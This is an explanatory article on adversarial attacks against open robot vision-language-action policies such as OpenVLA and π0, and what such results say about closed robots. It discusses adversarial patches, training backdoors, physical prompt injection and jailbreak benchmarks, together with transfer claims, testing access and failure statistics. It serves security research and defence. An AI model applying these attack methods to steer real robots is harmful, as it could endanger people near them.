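# What attacks on open robot policies show about proprietary robots

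## Open policies, closed robots and three claims about transfer

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. It is one kind of policy, which in robotics means a learned program that chooses a robot's next movement from what the robot observes. Since 2024, universities and companies have released policies with weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that anyone can download. Security researchers attack these open policies by, for instance, laying a printed pattern on the table or altering the instruction, and count how often the robot fails its task. Google DeepMind, the humanoid maker Figure and other companies keep the weights of their robot models private, so outsiders can rarely run the same experiments on them.

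A result on an open policy is therefore often the closest available evidence about a closed system, meaning a robot or robot model with private weights, together with the software and safety controls around it. How useful this evidence is depends on how similar the two robots are and on what someone concludes from it, because "the attack transfers" can mean at least three different things.

### From a picture to a movement

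OpenVLA, the policy introduced in *OpenVLA* (Kim et al., 2024), shows the usual path through a VLA. The kitchen task "put eggplant into pot", from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), is enough to illustrate it.

A camera beside the table takes one picture, which the software shrinks to 224 by 224 pixels. The picture goes into the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numerical features. OpenVLA's encoder consists of two networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, that other groups had already trained on large image collections. SigLIP's features relate more to what an object is, while DINOv2's relate more to where things are. Each network divides the picture into 256 tiles and computes a list of numbers for each tile, and the encoder joins each tile's two lists. A small network called the projector converts each joined list into the format a language model uses for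 words. The 256 tiles and the words of the instruction then form a single sequence.

The language model is Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. It normally continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Kim and colleagues retrained it to produce seven tokens that represent a movement: three for the gripper's shift in space, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. To turn movements into tokens, they took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each of the seven numbers in the training data and divided it into 256 equal bins. If that range were −2.56 to +2.56 centimetres for sideways shifts, each bin would be 0.02 centimetres wide, and a small shift to the left would become the number of a bin. The 256 bins replaced the 256 least used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary.

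*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots of this kind, places the VLA in the middle of a longer pipeline. Sensing comes before the VLA, and control software after it converts the chosen movement into commands the joints can carry out. Then the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. Over many cycles, the gripper descends on the eggplant, closes, lifts and lets go above the pot.

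Two features of this design matter for attacks. First, every stage from pixel to movement token is arithmetic, so anyone who holds the weights can calculate the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would raise or lower the score of each possible movement. An adversarial patch, a visible printed or pasted pattern computed to make a model fail, is typically made through many small adjustments along such gradients. Second, OpenVLA keeps no history. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes its input at each step as a single image and the instruction. A card that stays on the table is therefore part of the input to every new choice, and the robot has no earlier image without the card to rely on.

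### OpenVLA, Octo and π0

Kim and colleagues at Stanford, UC Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and other institutions released OpenVLA in June 2024. They trained it on 970,000 robot episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a dataset pooled from many laboratories. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters. This helps explain why so much later work starts from OpenVLA. Its action head, the part of a policy that turns internal features into movement commands, is the language model's output layer and produces discrete tokens.

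Octo is a month older and far smaller. A team led from UC Berkeley released versions with 27 million and 93 million parameters, trained on 800,000 episodes from the same pool (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, *Octo*, 2024). Octo has no vision-language model, so it is a VLA only in the loose sense that it maps images and language to actions. A ready-made text encoder processes the instruction, a few shallow layers process the image, and a transformer trained on robot data combines the two. Its action head uses diffusion, starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step until a short sequence of movements remains. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) classifies Octo as straddling two of its categories, because Octo serves the same purpose as the token-producing VLAs but generates actions differently.

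The company Physical Intelligence described π0 in October 2024. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and added an "action expert" of 300 million more. The inputs are two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The output is a block of 50 future movements, which at the top rate of 50 a second covers one second of motion. The action head uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. It begins with a block of random numbers A and repeats one small update ten times:

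A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 × v(A(τ), o)

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished block of movements), o stands for the images, instruction and joint angles, and v is the direction the trained network computes at each step. Physical Intelligence (2025) released the weights on 4 February 2025, including a version fine-tuned for LIBERO, the set of simulated table-top tasks on which researchers test most open policies.

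A policy's action head can be replaced. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* describes OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps OpenVLA's encoder and language model but replaces the output layer with a small network that produces continuous numbers. Two policies built on the same encoder and language model can therefore output movements in different forms.

All three policies are old by late-2026 standards. Xiaomi opened its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). In November the video-generation company Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2% over 1,200 attempts on the RoboLab-120 test, higher than that of any VLA with open weights. A release can also be only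 partly open. For π0.5, the successor to π0, Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* lists components of the original system that Physical Intelligence did not publish, including the one that predicts subtasks, so an attack on the downloadable version does not test the whole system.

Google DeepMind's newest closed system is Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA that Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*) announced on 10 November 2026. Its July predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, can control a humanoid from feet to fingertips. Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*) offered it only to early-access partners. Helix, which Figure calls its "proprietary vision-language-action AI", runs on board the company's Figure 03 humanoid.

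### Surrogate, victim and access

An attacker without access to a robot's model can build the attack on another model. The surrogate is the model the attacker uses to build the attack, and the victim is the model or robot the attacker then tries it on. When researchers compute a patch on OpenVLA and test it on OpenVLA, OpenVLA is both the surrogate and the victim.

White-box access is access to a model's weights and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or has had no contact with the model before the attack. Gong and colleagues treat no access as a separate level and add a gray-box level for cases in between. An attacker who can send a thousand test images to a robot model can improve an attack by trial and error, whereas one who first encounters the robot in a warehouse has only one attempt.

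None of these levels describes access to the robot's surroundings. Anyone who can walk past the table can leave a card on it, even if they know nothing about the model.

### One patch, three claims

Direct transfer is the claim that an attack built on one model works unchanged on another. In a hypothetical test, two robot arms at identical tables are each told to put an eggplant into a pot. Arm A runs an open policy and arm B a closed one. A researcher computes an adversarial patch on A's policy, prints it at postcard size and lays it beside A's pot. A's gripper veers towards the patch and closes on nothing. When the researcher moves the patch to B's table, B still puts the eggplant into the pot repeatedly, so the claim is false for this patch and these two arms.

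B's maker now lets the researcher work with the private weights. The researcher repeats the procedure with B's gradients in place of A's and gets a card in quite different colours. With this card in view, B's gripper stops short of the eggplant. This is method transfer, which means that the same procedure works on another model once the researcher rebuilds the attack with access to that model. The method has transferred even though the two cards differ and the new one may have no effect on A.

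Meanwhile, a colleague who has seen neither set of weights tries ordinary magazine covers and cereal boxes on both tables. Some covers draw A's gripper off course and some draw B's, though not always the same ones. The two arms have a common weakness, meaning that they fail on the same kind of input, here flat printed pictures near the work area, however the failure is found.

The first card had no effect on B because its colours were calculated from A's weights, and B's encoder turns the same colours into different features. One card is more likely to work on two policies the more they have in common, and some overlap can be expected because recent VLAs tend to start from the same few models. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists only a handful of vision-language models, mostly of 2 to 4 billion parameters, as their usual bases. But further training can change the encoder. Kim and colleagues found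 that OpenVLA performed well only if its vision encoder was trained further, and they made 27 passes through the robot data. Two teams that start with the same SigLIP weights and train on different robots will end up with different encoders, and knowing which components they used is not enough to work out how different.

Each claim needs its own test. Every test compares the attack card with a blank or scrambled control card of the same size in the same place, because any object near the pot may get in the way and every policy sometimes fails without an attack.

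| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | A's patch, unchanged, makes B fail clearly more often than the control card does | Over many attempts B fails no more often with A's patch than with the control card, while A still fails with the same print in the same light |
| Method transfer | The procedure, rerun with access to B, produces a patch that makes B fail clearly more often than the control card does | The procedure, rerun on B with as much effort as it received on A, produces only patches that do no more than the control card |
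| Common weakness | Both arms fail clearly more often on a kind of input that the testers named in advance | A wide search through that kind of input, by several procedures, finds failures on one arm and none on the other |

A few trials will seldom settle any of these claims. If B fails four times in twenty with the patch and twice in twenty with the blank card, chance could easily explain the difference, and it could just as easily hide a real effect. One ineffective card refutes direct transfer only for that card. Showing more broadly that patches from A do not work on B requires testing many cards, produced by more than one procedure.

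Method transfer is hard to judge because an attack may change so much when adapted to a new model that it is no longer the same method. An attack on OpenVLA can aim to raise the score of a wrong movement token. π0 in its original form has no such scores and instead produces a block of continuous numbers over ten updates, so a researcher must rewrite the attack's objective. Success after a light rewrite supports the claim that the method transfers, but after a heavy rewrite, success may show only that a skilled person with the weights can find some way to break π0, and failure may reflect a poor rewrite rather than a robust model.

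A claim of common weakness is useful only if it defines the kind of input narrowly. Every policy fails on some picture, so a kind as broad as "unusual images" makes the claim true of any two robots and useless to both owners. "A postcard-sized print that lies beside the target and does not cover it" is narrow enough that the claim could be false, and a maker could act on it.

Evidence for either of the other two claims also establishes a common weakness. If A's card works on B, both arms share at least a weakness to that card. If a rebuilt patch works on B, both are open to patches of some sort. But a common weakness does not establish either of the other claims. A colleague can demonstrate one with magazine covers, without any evidence that A's card or a gradient calculation on B would have any effect. Common weakness is therefore the easiest of the three claims to establish and the least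 specific about what an attacker could do tomorrow.

The three claims also matter to different people. Direct transfer is the most urgent concern for anyone who runs a closed robot in a public place, since it would let a stranger prepare an attack at home on a downloaded policy. Method transfer matters to the maker, who has the weights and can run the procedure as a test, and it would matter to everyone else if those weights leaked. A common weakness matters even to an owner whose robot nobody is trying to attack, because a poster or a patterned tablecloth could trigger it by accident.

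An outsider who gets hold of a closed robot can test direct transfer and common weakness by placing cards on a table. They can also use attack procedures that need only inputs and outputs, if the robot's interface allows enough trials. Gradient-based procedures need the model's weights, so evidence about whether they work on Gemini Robotics 2.5 or Helix has to come from Google DeepMind and Figure, or from people they give access to.

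## How researchers choose which robot to attack

### Where attack research concentrates

Researchers mostly attack models they can download. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems. VLAs are the largest group of targets, with 25 records, and none of those 25 titles names a closed robot model. Language models that plan a robot's tasks are next, with 14 records. The field is young, with one record each from 2022 and 2023, five from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from 2026 up to 15 August.

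Liu and colleagues note that researchers still run a large share of these tests mainly in simulation. In their appendix, they label each attack by how it was tested. The totals for the 25 attacks on VLAs are as follows.

| How the researchers tested the attack | VLA attacks |
|---|---|
| Simulation and a real robot | 8 |
| Simulation and "physical tests" or real-world trials | 5 |
| Simulation only, with an attack described as physically realizable or transferable | 2 |
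| Simulation only | 9 |
| Offline test of the model, without a robot or simulator | 1 |

Between eight and 13 of the 25 attacks therefore reached a real robot. The exact number is unclear because the five attacks in the second row had a physical test, which can be a complete task on a moving arm or only a photograph of a printed pattern. Physical testing has become slightly more common, with four of the nine VLA attacks from 2025 going beyond simulation, compared with nine of the 16 from 2026.

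Four of the eight real-robot attacks are backdoors, in which someone tampers with a policy's training so that it misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular object on the table. An outsider could plant one in a closed model only by getting tampered data or components into the maker's training process. A successful backdoor in an open policy is therefore evidence for method transfer at most. It gives no reason to think that the same trigger would affect a robot trained on clean data. In the other four attacks and the five "physical tests", researchers left the policy unchanged and interfered with its instruction, sensors or surroundings, in most cases with an adversarial patch. These nine attacks matter most to someone who operates a closed robot where strangers can reach it.

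The subjects of the papers are just as uneven. Half of the 58 records involve cameras and other sensors, and half involve the interface through which a model issues actions (a record can count towards both). Only two involve stored context or memory, four involve messages between robots, and six involve networks, cloud services and the software that connects a robot's parts. Liu and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the popularity of VLAs and to the ease of measuring attacks on vision and action, and warn against treating the number of papers as a measure of risk. Their warning is especially relevant to closed robots, because a commercial product may depend on a cloud connection, a long-term memory and fleet software, none of which a researcher gets by downloading OpenVLA.

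The other large survey, by Gong and colleagues, started with 290 candidate papers, kept 118 after reading them in full and coded 96. It is a limited check on the survey by Liu and colleagues, who used it as one of their main starting points, so the two collections overlap by design. Gong and colleagues also rated each attack's strength under the conditions chosen in its original paper, so two attacks with the same rating may have undergone very different tests.

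### Why the same policies recur

OpenVLA is the most common target in the VLA papers, usually in a version fine-tuned for LIBERO. Its descendant OpenVLA-OFT and the π0 family also appear repeatedly. Liu and colleagues record the type of model in each study but not its name, so their table can't be used to rank the targets exactly. Two of the 2026 titles do specify flow-matching VLAs, which include π0.

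A gradient-based attack first requires downloadable weights. Checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) already fine-tuned on LIBERO also save weeks of work. A laboratory can download one and begin attacking it the same day, on tasks with a built-in test of success. Otherwise, it would have to collect demonstrations, train the policy and show that it works before an attack could be informative.

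Researchers also have a reason to keep attacking the same policy, which is that they can compare their results with earlier work. A new attack looks convincing if it beats previous attacks on the same policy and tasks, and reviewers tend to ask for that comparison. Each paper on OpenVLA therefore gives the next team another reason to use it, even after stronger policies appear.

Memory requirements also limit the choice. At two bytes per weight, OpenVLA's 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, π0's 3.3 billion about 6.6, and the larger Octo model's 93 million less than 0.2. Computing a gradient takes more memory, because the computer must also store the model's intermediate results, but a university group can do it for these models on one rented graphics card. A model the size of RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, would need 110 gigabytes for the weights alone, which is more than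 most graphics cards hold.

The 25 papers are therefore far from 25 independent samples of robot policies. Many measure the same few models on the same simulated tables, so they provide good evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about robots in general. The published results probably also overrepresent successful attacks. Researchers seldom publish a paper about a patch that fails on every policy, and a team that tries four policies has an incentive to feature the two on which the attack worked. Neither survey can correct for unpublished experiments.

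### What a small laboratory can use

A simulator needs only computing time. Researchers can run thousands of attempts, repeat each with and without the attack, and swap one open policy for another. This is enough to test direct transfer and method transfer between open policies. Researchers cannot test a closed model this way unless its maker runs the test or provides an interface. Liu and colleagues write that simulators often idealize vision, physical forces, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops. A printed pattern that works in simulation might fail on a real robot because of these differences.

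Low-cost arms have made physical tests affordable. Parts for the SO-101, an open design that Hugging Face's robot software supports, cost a little over $100 per arm when it appeared in 2025, and a second arm for demonstrating tasks by hand costs about the same. Sturdier research arms cost from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. With an arm and several open policies, a laboratory can test all three claims among those policies with real lighting and cameras. The main cost is labour, because each policy needs demonstrations from that arm and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt.

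Researchers can avoid buying a robot by using a shared one remotely. University projects such as RoboArena and AutoEval, both from 2025, use their own robot arms to run policies that outsiders submit. Access depends more on the hosts' rules and spare time than on money. An outside researcher usually cannot place a card printed with the attack pattern on the robot's table, but may be able to paste the pattern into the camera image before their own policy receives it. Such a test can show whether a pattern made to attack one open policy works unchanged on another in real scenes, but not whether it still works when printed.

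Buying a commercial quadruped or humanoid is the cheapest way to own a closed system. The Chinese company Unitree launched its Go2 quadruped in 2023 at a starting price of $1,600 and its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000, but editions that accept custom programs cost considerably more. The US government also moved in 2026 to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The owner of such a robot can test direct transfer and common weakness on the complete product, including its safety controls. Researchers have already made a Go2 carry out harmful instructions. But a quadruped that takes spoken commands through a language model may contain no VLA, so researchers can learn little from it about patches that misdirect a gripper.

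### Access to Google's models

Google opened one of its robot models, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to developers on 30 July 2026 through the Gemini API (a paid interface for programs) and the Google AI Studio website (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). ER stands for embodied reasoning. The model watches video and plans a task in steps, and a separate VLA produces the movements. ER 2 runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash and produces only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

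Outsiders can therefore test claims about the planner. They could test direct transfer by adding a patch built on an open vision-language model to a photograph of the table and asking ER 2 where the pot is. They could test for a common weakness with physical prompt injection, which means placing text in the robot's surroundings that its model treats as an instruction. Neither experiment would show whether a patch can pull the gripper of Gemini Robotics 2.5 off course, because ER 2 does not compute the gripper's movements.

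A laboratory can connect ER 2 to an open VLA on its own arm and attack the combination, which is closed at the planning stage and open at the movement stage. For such systems, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting two success rates. The planning rate is the share of tasks in which the plan adopts the attacker's goal, and the execution rate is the share in which the physical scene ends up as the attacker wanted. If an injected note changes the plan in 40 of 100 tasks and the arm completes the attacker's goal in 10, the rates are 40% and 10%. The ratio of the second to the first, 0.25, roughly estimates how often a changed plan leads to the physical result the attacker wanted. Both rates are needed because the planning rate alone would overstate the physical danger and the execution rate alone would hide how easily the planner was misled. The execution rate might also be low because the VLA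 is clumsy, in which case a more capable one would carry out the attacker's plan more often.

The queries are cheap. CloudPrice's *gemini robotics er 2 preview*, a third-party listing, gives $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, a test using 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 1.4 cents, and 10,000 such tests would cost $140.

The contract restricts researchers more than the price does. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids users to reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the service, including the weights, and to bypass its safety features. The ban on replication probably rules out training a surrogate model to imitate the victim's answers, which is a standard black-box technique. The rule on safety features plainly covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its maker trained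 it to refuse. It is less clear whether the rule covers a picture that only makes ER 2 misjudge the position of a pot, so a careful laboratory would ask Google before sending thousands of them. The model card also excludes safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transportation.

Results from ER 2 are easier to publish than those from some other early releases. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restricts customers from disclosing the output of certain preview products to third parties, but exempts ER 2 when customers use it on the company's enterprise platform. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark of how well robotics models resist jailbreaks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Running the same tests on an open planner and a closed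 one is a direct way to look for a common weakness, if the closed model's terms allow it.

Companies can also shut down closed models. When Google introduced ER 2, it told users of ER 1.6 to switch because the previous version would shut down at the end of August, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*. After a shutdown, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on the old model or check a disputed result. But anyone who saved the OpenVLA weights in 2024 can still run the same model.

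Google's VLAs are available only by arrangement. Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November, and Google DeepMind directs people who want to test it to a waitlist. The smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself, is open to "trusted testers". The Next Web reported that the programme had more than 100 testers in total. Testers can adapt the on-device model to a robot new to it with fewer than 200 examples, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. They would have to supply or borrow suitable hardware, and the company warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that it has not tested its models on every make of robot.

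Of these routes, only a vendor partnership could test all three claims on a closed VLA. Even then, a partner who can run or adapt the model may not see its weights, which a gradient-based test of method transfer needs. The vendor may also want a say in what the tester publishes. If vendors approve favourable results more readily than embarrassing ones, the few published tests of closed VLAs will make those models look safer than they are, while the papers on open policies err in the opposite direction.

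### Three levels of testing

Liu and colleagues recommend testing attacks at three levels, which helps researchers find where an attack stops working. Level 1 uses standard simulators for large experiments that other groups can repeat. Level 2 moves the attack from digital images to real sensors. A laboratory might print the card, photograph it with the robot's camera from several angles and distances, and feed the pictures to the policy while the arm stays still. At Level 3 the robot performs the whole task, and each movement changes what the camera records next.

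A patch may work on both the surrogate and the victim in simulation but have no effect on the victim's arm when printed on a card. The victim may have resisted the patch, or the printer may have dulled the colours the patch depends on. At Level 2, the laboratory can distinguish these explanations by showing photographs of the card to the surrogate. If the surrogate no longer responds either, the printing caused the failure and the experiment has not yet tested transfer. According to the labels in the survey's appendix, 11 of the 25 VLA attacks stopped at Level 1, including the two described as physically realizable or transferable.

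For high-risk physical trials, the survey lists safety cages, low speed and low force, soft targets, and an independent emergency stop. For the eggplant task, this could mean a foam eggplant, a plastic pot, a clear screen around the table and a switch that cuts power to the motors directly. The switch should not depend on the computer that runs the policy. An attacked policy may send the arm somewhere unexpected, and a stop button that works through the same software might respond too late or not at all.

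Liu and colleagues also want researchers to state what access an attack needed, how many queries it used and how well the policy performed when it wasn't under attack. With these details, a reader can judge whether an outsider with only a printer could carry out the same attack.

### Choosing two surrogates and a victim for $5,000

A hypothetical laboratory has $5,000 for equipment and computing, excluding salaries. It wants to know whether adversarial patches built on open policies might affect a closed VLA it cannot access, such as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2.

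The laboratory chooses π0 as a stand-in for the closed robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the closed model builds on the company's on-device Gemma models, and PaliGemma, the base of π0, comes from the same broad family. The relationship is loose because models in the family can process images differently, but OpenVLA and Octo have no comparable link to the closed model. One team member keeps the π0 weights, so the people who build the patches see only the robot, as they would with a commercial product.

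Even a weak policy can serve as a surrogate if the laboratory can compute its gradients. OpenVLA is a natural choice because its vision encoder includes SigLIP, and PaliGemma's image encoder also started from SigLIP. The laboratory rejects OpenVLA-OFT as the other surrogate because it shares so much with OpenVLA that success with both would be little more informative than success with one. It picks Octo instead, which processes images with a few shallow layers of its own and has much less in common with π0.

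The costs below are assumptions for the example, with computing at $2.50 an hour.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three low-cost arms (one as a spare), cameras, table and lamps | $900 |
| Screen, power switch, soft objects and printing | $300 |
| 600 hours on a rented graphics card | $1,500 |
| 10,000 queries to ER 2 | $140 |
| Reserve | $2,160 |

The laboratory fine-tunes all three policies on the same demonstrations and builds five cards on each surrogate, OpenVLA and Octo, with equal effort. It first checks that every card disrupts the surrogate it came from, which takes 200 attempts including controls. It then runs π0 for 100 attempts each with the OpenVLA cards, the Octo cards and scrambled control cards. At two minutes per attempt, the 500 attempts take about 17 hours.

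If only the OpenVLA cards disrupt π0, the shared SigLIP ancestry is a plausible explanation, though one comparison cannot prove it. If both sets work, the weakness probably does not depend on the SigLIP encoder, and the laboratory has more reason to worry about closed robots whose components it does not know. If neither works, the team member with the weights can release them, and the laboratory can build five new cards using π0's gradients. This follow-up tests whether the attack method transfers. It would be impossible with a closed product, which is a good reason to use an open victim.

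The robot might fail in 15 of 100 attempts with the control cards and 30 of 100 with the OpenVLA cards. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% range for the difference would be about 4 to 26 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because the 100 attempts use only five cards, and one unusually effective card could account for most of the extra failures. The laboratory should therefore publish the result for each card.

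After checking that the terms allow it, the laboratory can spend the $140 it sets aside for queries on showing ER 2 photographs of the same cards and asking where the pot is. This adds a small test of direct transfer to a closed model, though only for locating objects.

The laboratory could also have afforded a commercial quadruped at Unitree's launch price, but it leaves one out because a legged robot cannot attempt the eggplant task, so its failures would not be comparable with the arm's. The reserve is for a more likely problem: π0 may never learn the task well on such a cheap arm. If the arm drops the eggplant in half its attempts with nothing unusual on the table, the laboratory will need better hardware or an easier task before it prints any cards.

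## Measuring a policy's ordinary failures first

If a policy often drops the eggplant when nobody attacks it, many of its failures under attack would have happened anyway. To judge the attack, a researcher needs the clean failure rate, which is the share of tasks the policy fails without an attack.

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the failure rate under attack can be. The paper's own attack computes patches that resemble robot arms, and for comparison the researchers tested a plain picture of an arm that they had not optimised against any model. Without the picture, OpenVLA failed 16.0% of its attempts on LIBERO-Spatial and 45.2% on LIBERO-Long. With the picture in view, it failed 66.2% and 60.8%. The failure rates under attack are similar, but the picture added 50.2 percentage points on Spatial and only 15.6 on Long.

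LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the arrangement of the objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot must do in the same scene, and Long has longer tasks, most with several steps.

### Excess failure

Suppose a policy fails C% of its attempts when clean and T% under attack. If the attack ruins a share E of the attempts that would have succeeded, and rescues none that would have failed, then

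T = C + E × (100 − C)

and therefore

E = (T − C) / (100 − C)

The excess failure, E, is the share of otherwise successful attempts that fail under attack. Fu and colleagues ran 500 attempts per suite. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA failed 80 attempts without an attack and 331 with the arm picture. The 251 additional failures are 59.8% of the 420 attempts that succeeded without an attack, so E is 59.8%. The table shows the results for all four suites, including those for a patch of random noise.

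| OpenVLA on | Clean failure | With noise | With arm picture | Excess, noise | Excess, arm picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 16.0% | 26.8% | 66.2% | 12.9% | 59.8% |
| Object | 16.8% | 27.4% | 44.4% | 12.7% | 33.2% |
| Goal | 24.2% | 24.6% | 28.8% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Long | 45.2% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 6.2% | 28.5% |

After this correction, the picture is about twice as harmful on Spatial as on Long. Part of the harm may come from any strange patch in view. If we use the noise runs as the baseline instead of the clean runs, the result for Spatial is (66.2 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or 53.8%, so most of the effect there depends on what the picture shows.

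Fu and colleagues take the harm done by the arm picture as evidence that VLAs in general rely on seeing their own arm. The control runs support this much better for OpenVLA than for the study's other two policies, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The picture's excess failure on those two is at most 9.5% in any suite, and on LIBERO-Spatial it is 2.5% for UniVLA and 0.9% for CronusVLA. A large effect on OpenVLA is therefore weak evidence that a closed robot would react to the same picture.

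Averages can hide ordinary failures too. Across the 11 policy versions other than OpenVLA's Spatial version, the average failure rate with the arm picture is 19.6%. The average without any picture, which the study's table leaves blank, works out at 12.7%. Almost two thirds of the failures with the arm picture would therefore probably have occurred anyway.

Entomologists have long used the same calculation, called Abbott's formula, to allow for insects that would have died without the poison. *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation* describes a mosquito experiment in which researchers applied the formula when between 5% and 20% of the untreated insects died, and rejected and repeated any test in which more than 20% did. By that rule, OpenVLA's results on Goal and Long would be rejected. The 20% threshold has no special meaning for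 robots, but a high failure rate is still a reason for caution. The formula removes ordinary failures from the count, but a policy that fails nearly half its attempts probably succeeds only narrowly in many of the others, and almost any disturbance could make those fail.

OpenVLA's failures on LIBERO-Long are also due more to OpenVLA than to the difficulty of the tasks. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 90 million parameters that completed 92.4% of its attempts at these tasks, compared with a published 53.7% for OpenVLA.

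The assumption that an attack never makes an attempt succeed that would otherwise have failed is only approximately true. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a disturbance can turn failures into successes as well as the reverse. Excess failure is therefore a net figure and can be negative.

### What 500 attempts can establish

For a failure rate p, written as a fraction, the 95% margin of error over n independent attempts is roughly

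1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 attempts, the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points for OpenVLA's clean rate on Spatial and 4.4 points for its clean rate on Long. A comparison of two rates has a larger margin because both are uncertain. On Spatial, noise raised the failure rate by 10.8 points, with a 95% range of about 6 to 16, so the effect is very probably real. On Long, the rise was 3.4 points, with a range of about −3 to 10, so noise may have had no effect.

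A high clean failure rate also makes the estimate of excess failure less precise, because there are fewer successes to lose. For the arm picture, the range is about 54% to 65% on Spatial and 18% to 38% on Long, which is almost twice as wide for the same number of attempts. As with the five cards in the $5,000 experiment, the true uncertainty is larger than the range suggests. Here, that is because each suite has only ten tasks and the picture is always the same.

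Researchers can learn more from the same 500 attempts by pairing them, running each starting position once clean and once with the patch. On Long, OpenVLA failed 226 attempts when clean and 243 with noise. Chance would be a poor explanation for the 17 extra failures if 17 successes became failures and no failures became successes, but it would easily explain them if 97 successes became failures and 80 failures became successes. The totals are the same in both cases, so a study has to publish the outcome of every attempt for readers to tell them apart. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about claims of progress. From published scores alone, they could show that only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO were statistically significant.

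### Failures when nobody attacks

A low clean failure rate shows only how a policy performs under nearly ideal conditions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with only small changes to the objects' starting positions.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten open policies under seven kinds of change, one at a time. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or turned it by a few degrees. To change the layout, they added stray objects or moved the target. They started the arm in a different pose. They used a language model to rewrite the instructions, for example by adding irrelevant chat or describing an object indirectly. The other three changes were to lighting, background and image quality. Converting the policies' success rates into excess failure gives the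 following results for four of them.

| Policy | Clean failure | Excess, camera | Excess, arm's starting pose | Excess, layout | Excess, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 99% | 95% | 59% | 65% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.9% | 39% | 62% | 21% | 16% |
| π0 | 5.8% | 83% | 93% | 25% | 35% |
| UniVLA | 4.8% | 95% | 47% | 64% | 25% |

UniVLA fails fewer than one attempt in twenty under standard conditions, but almost every attempt when the camera moves. On a real table, bumping the camera while laying down a card could cause more failures than the card itself.

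Some of this fragility comes from the choice of cameras and training data. OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, completed 59.7% of attempts under camera changes, while a version without the wrist camera completed 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The maker of a closed robot may have done something similar, so open policies' failure rates are a poor guide to how well that robot copes with a moved camera.

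Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 attempts per task and found that success fell even more steeply when objects moved. Once the target was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes until the distance reached about 0.4. In one test they removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, and the gripper still closed where the bottle normally stood. Fei and colleagues report smaller losses from layout changes, which is compatible with this result because their layout category mixes stray objects with moved targets. When they separated the two, several policies, including π0, performed well with stray objects but much worse when the target moved.

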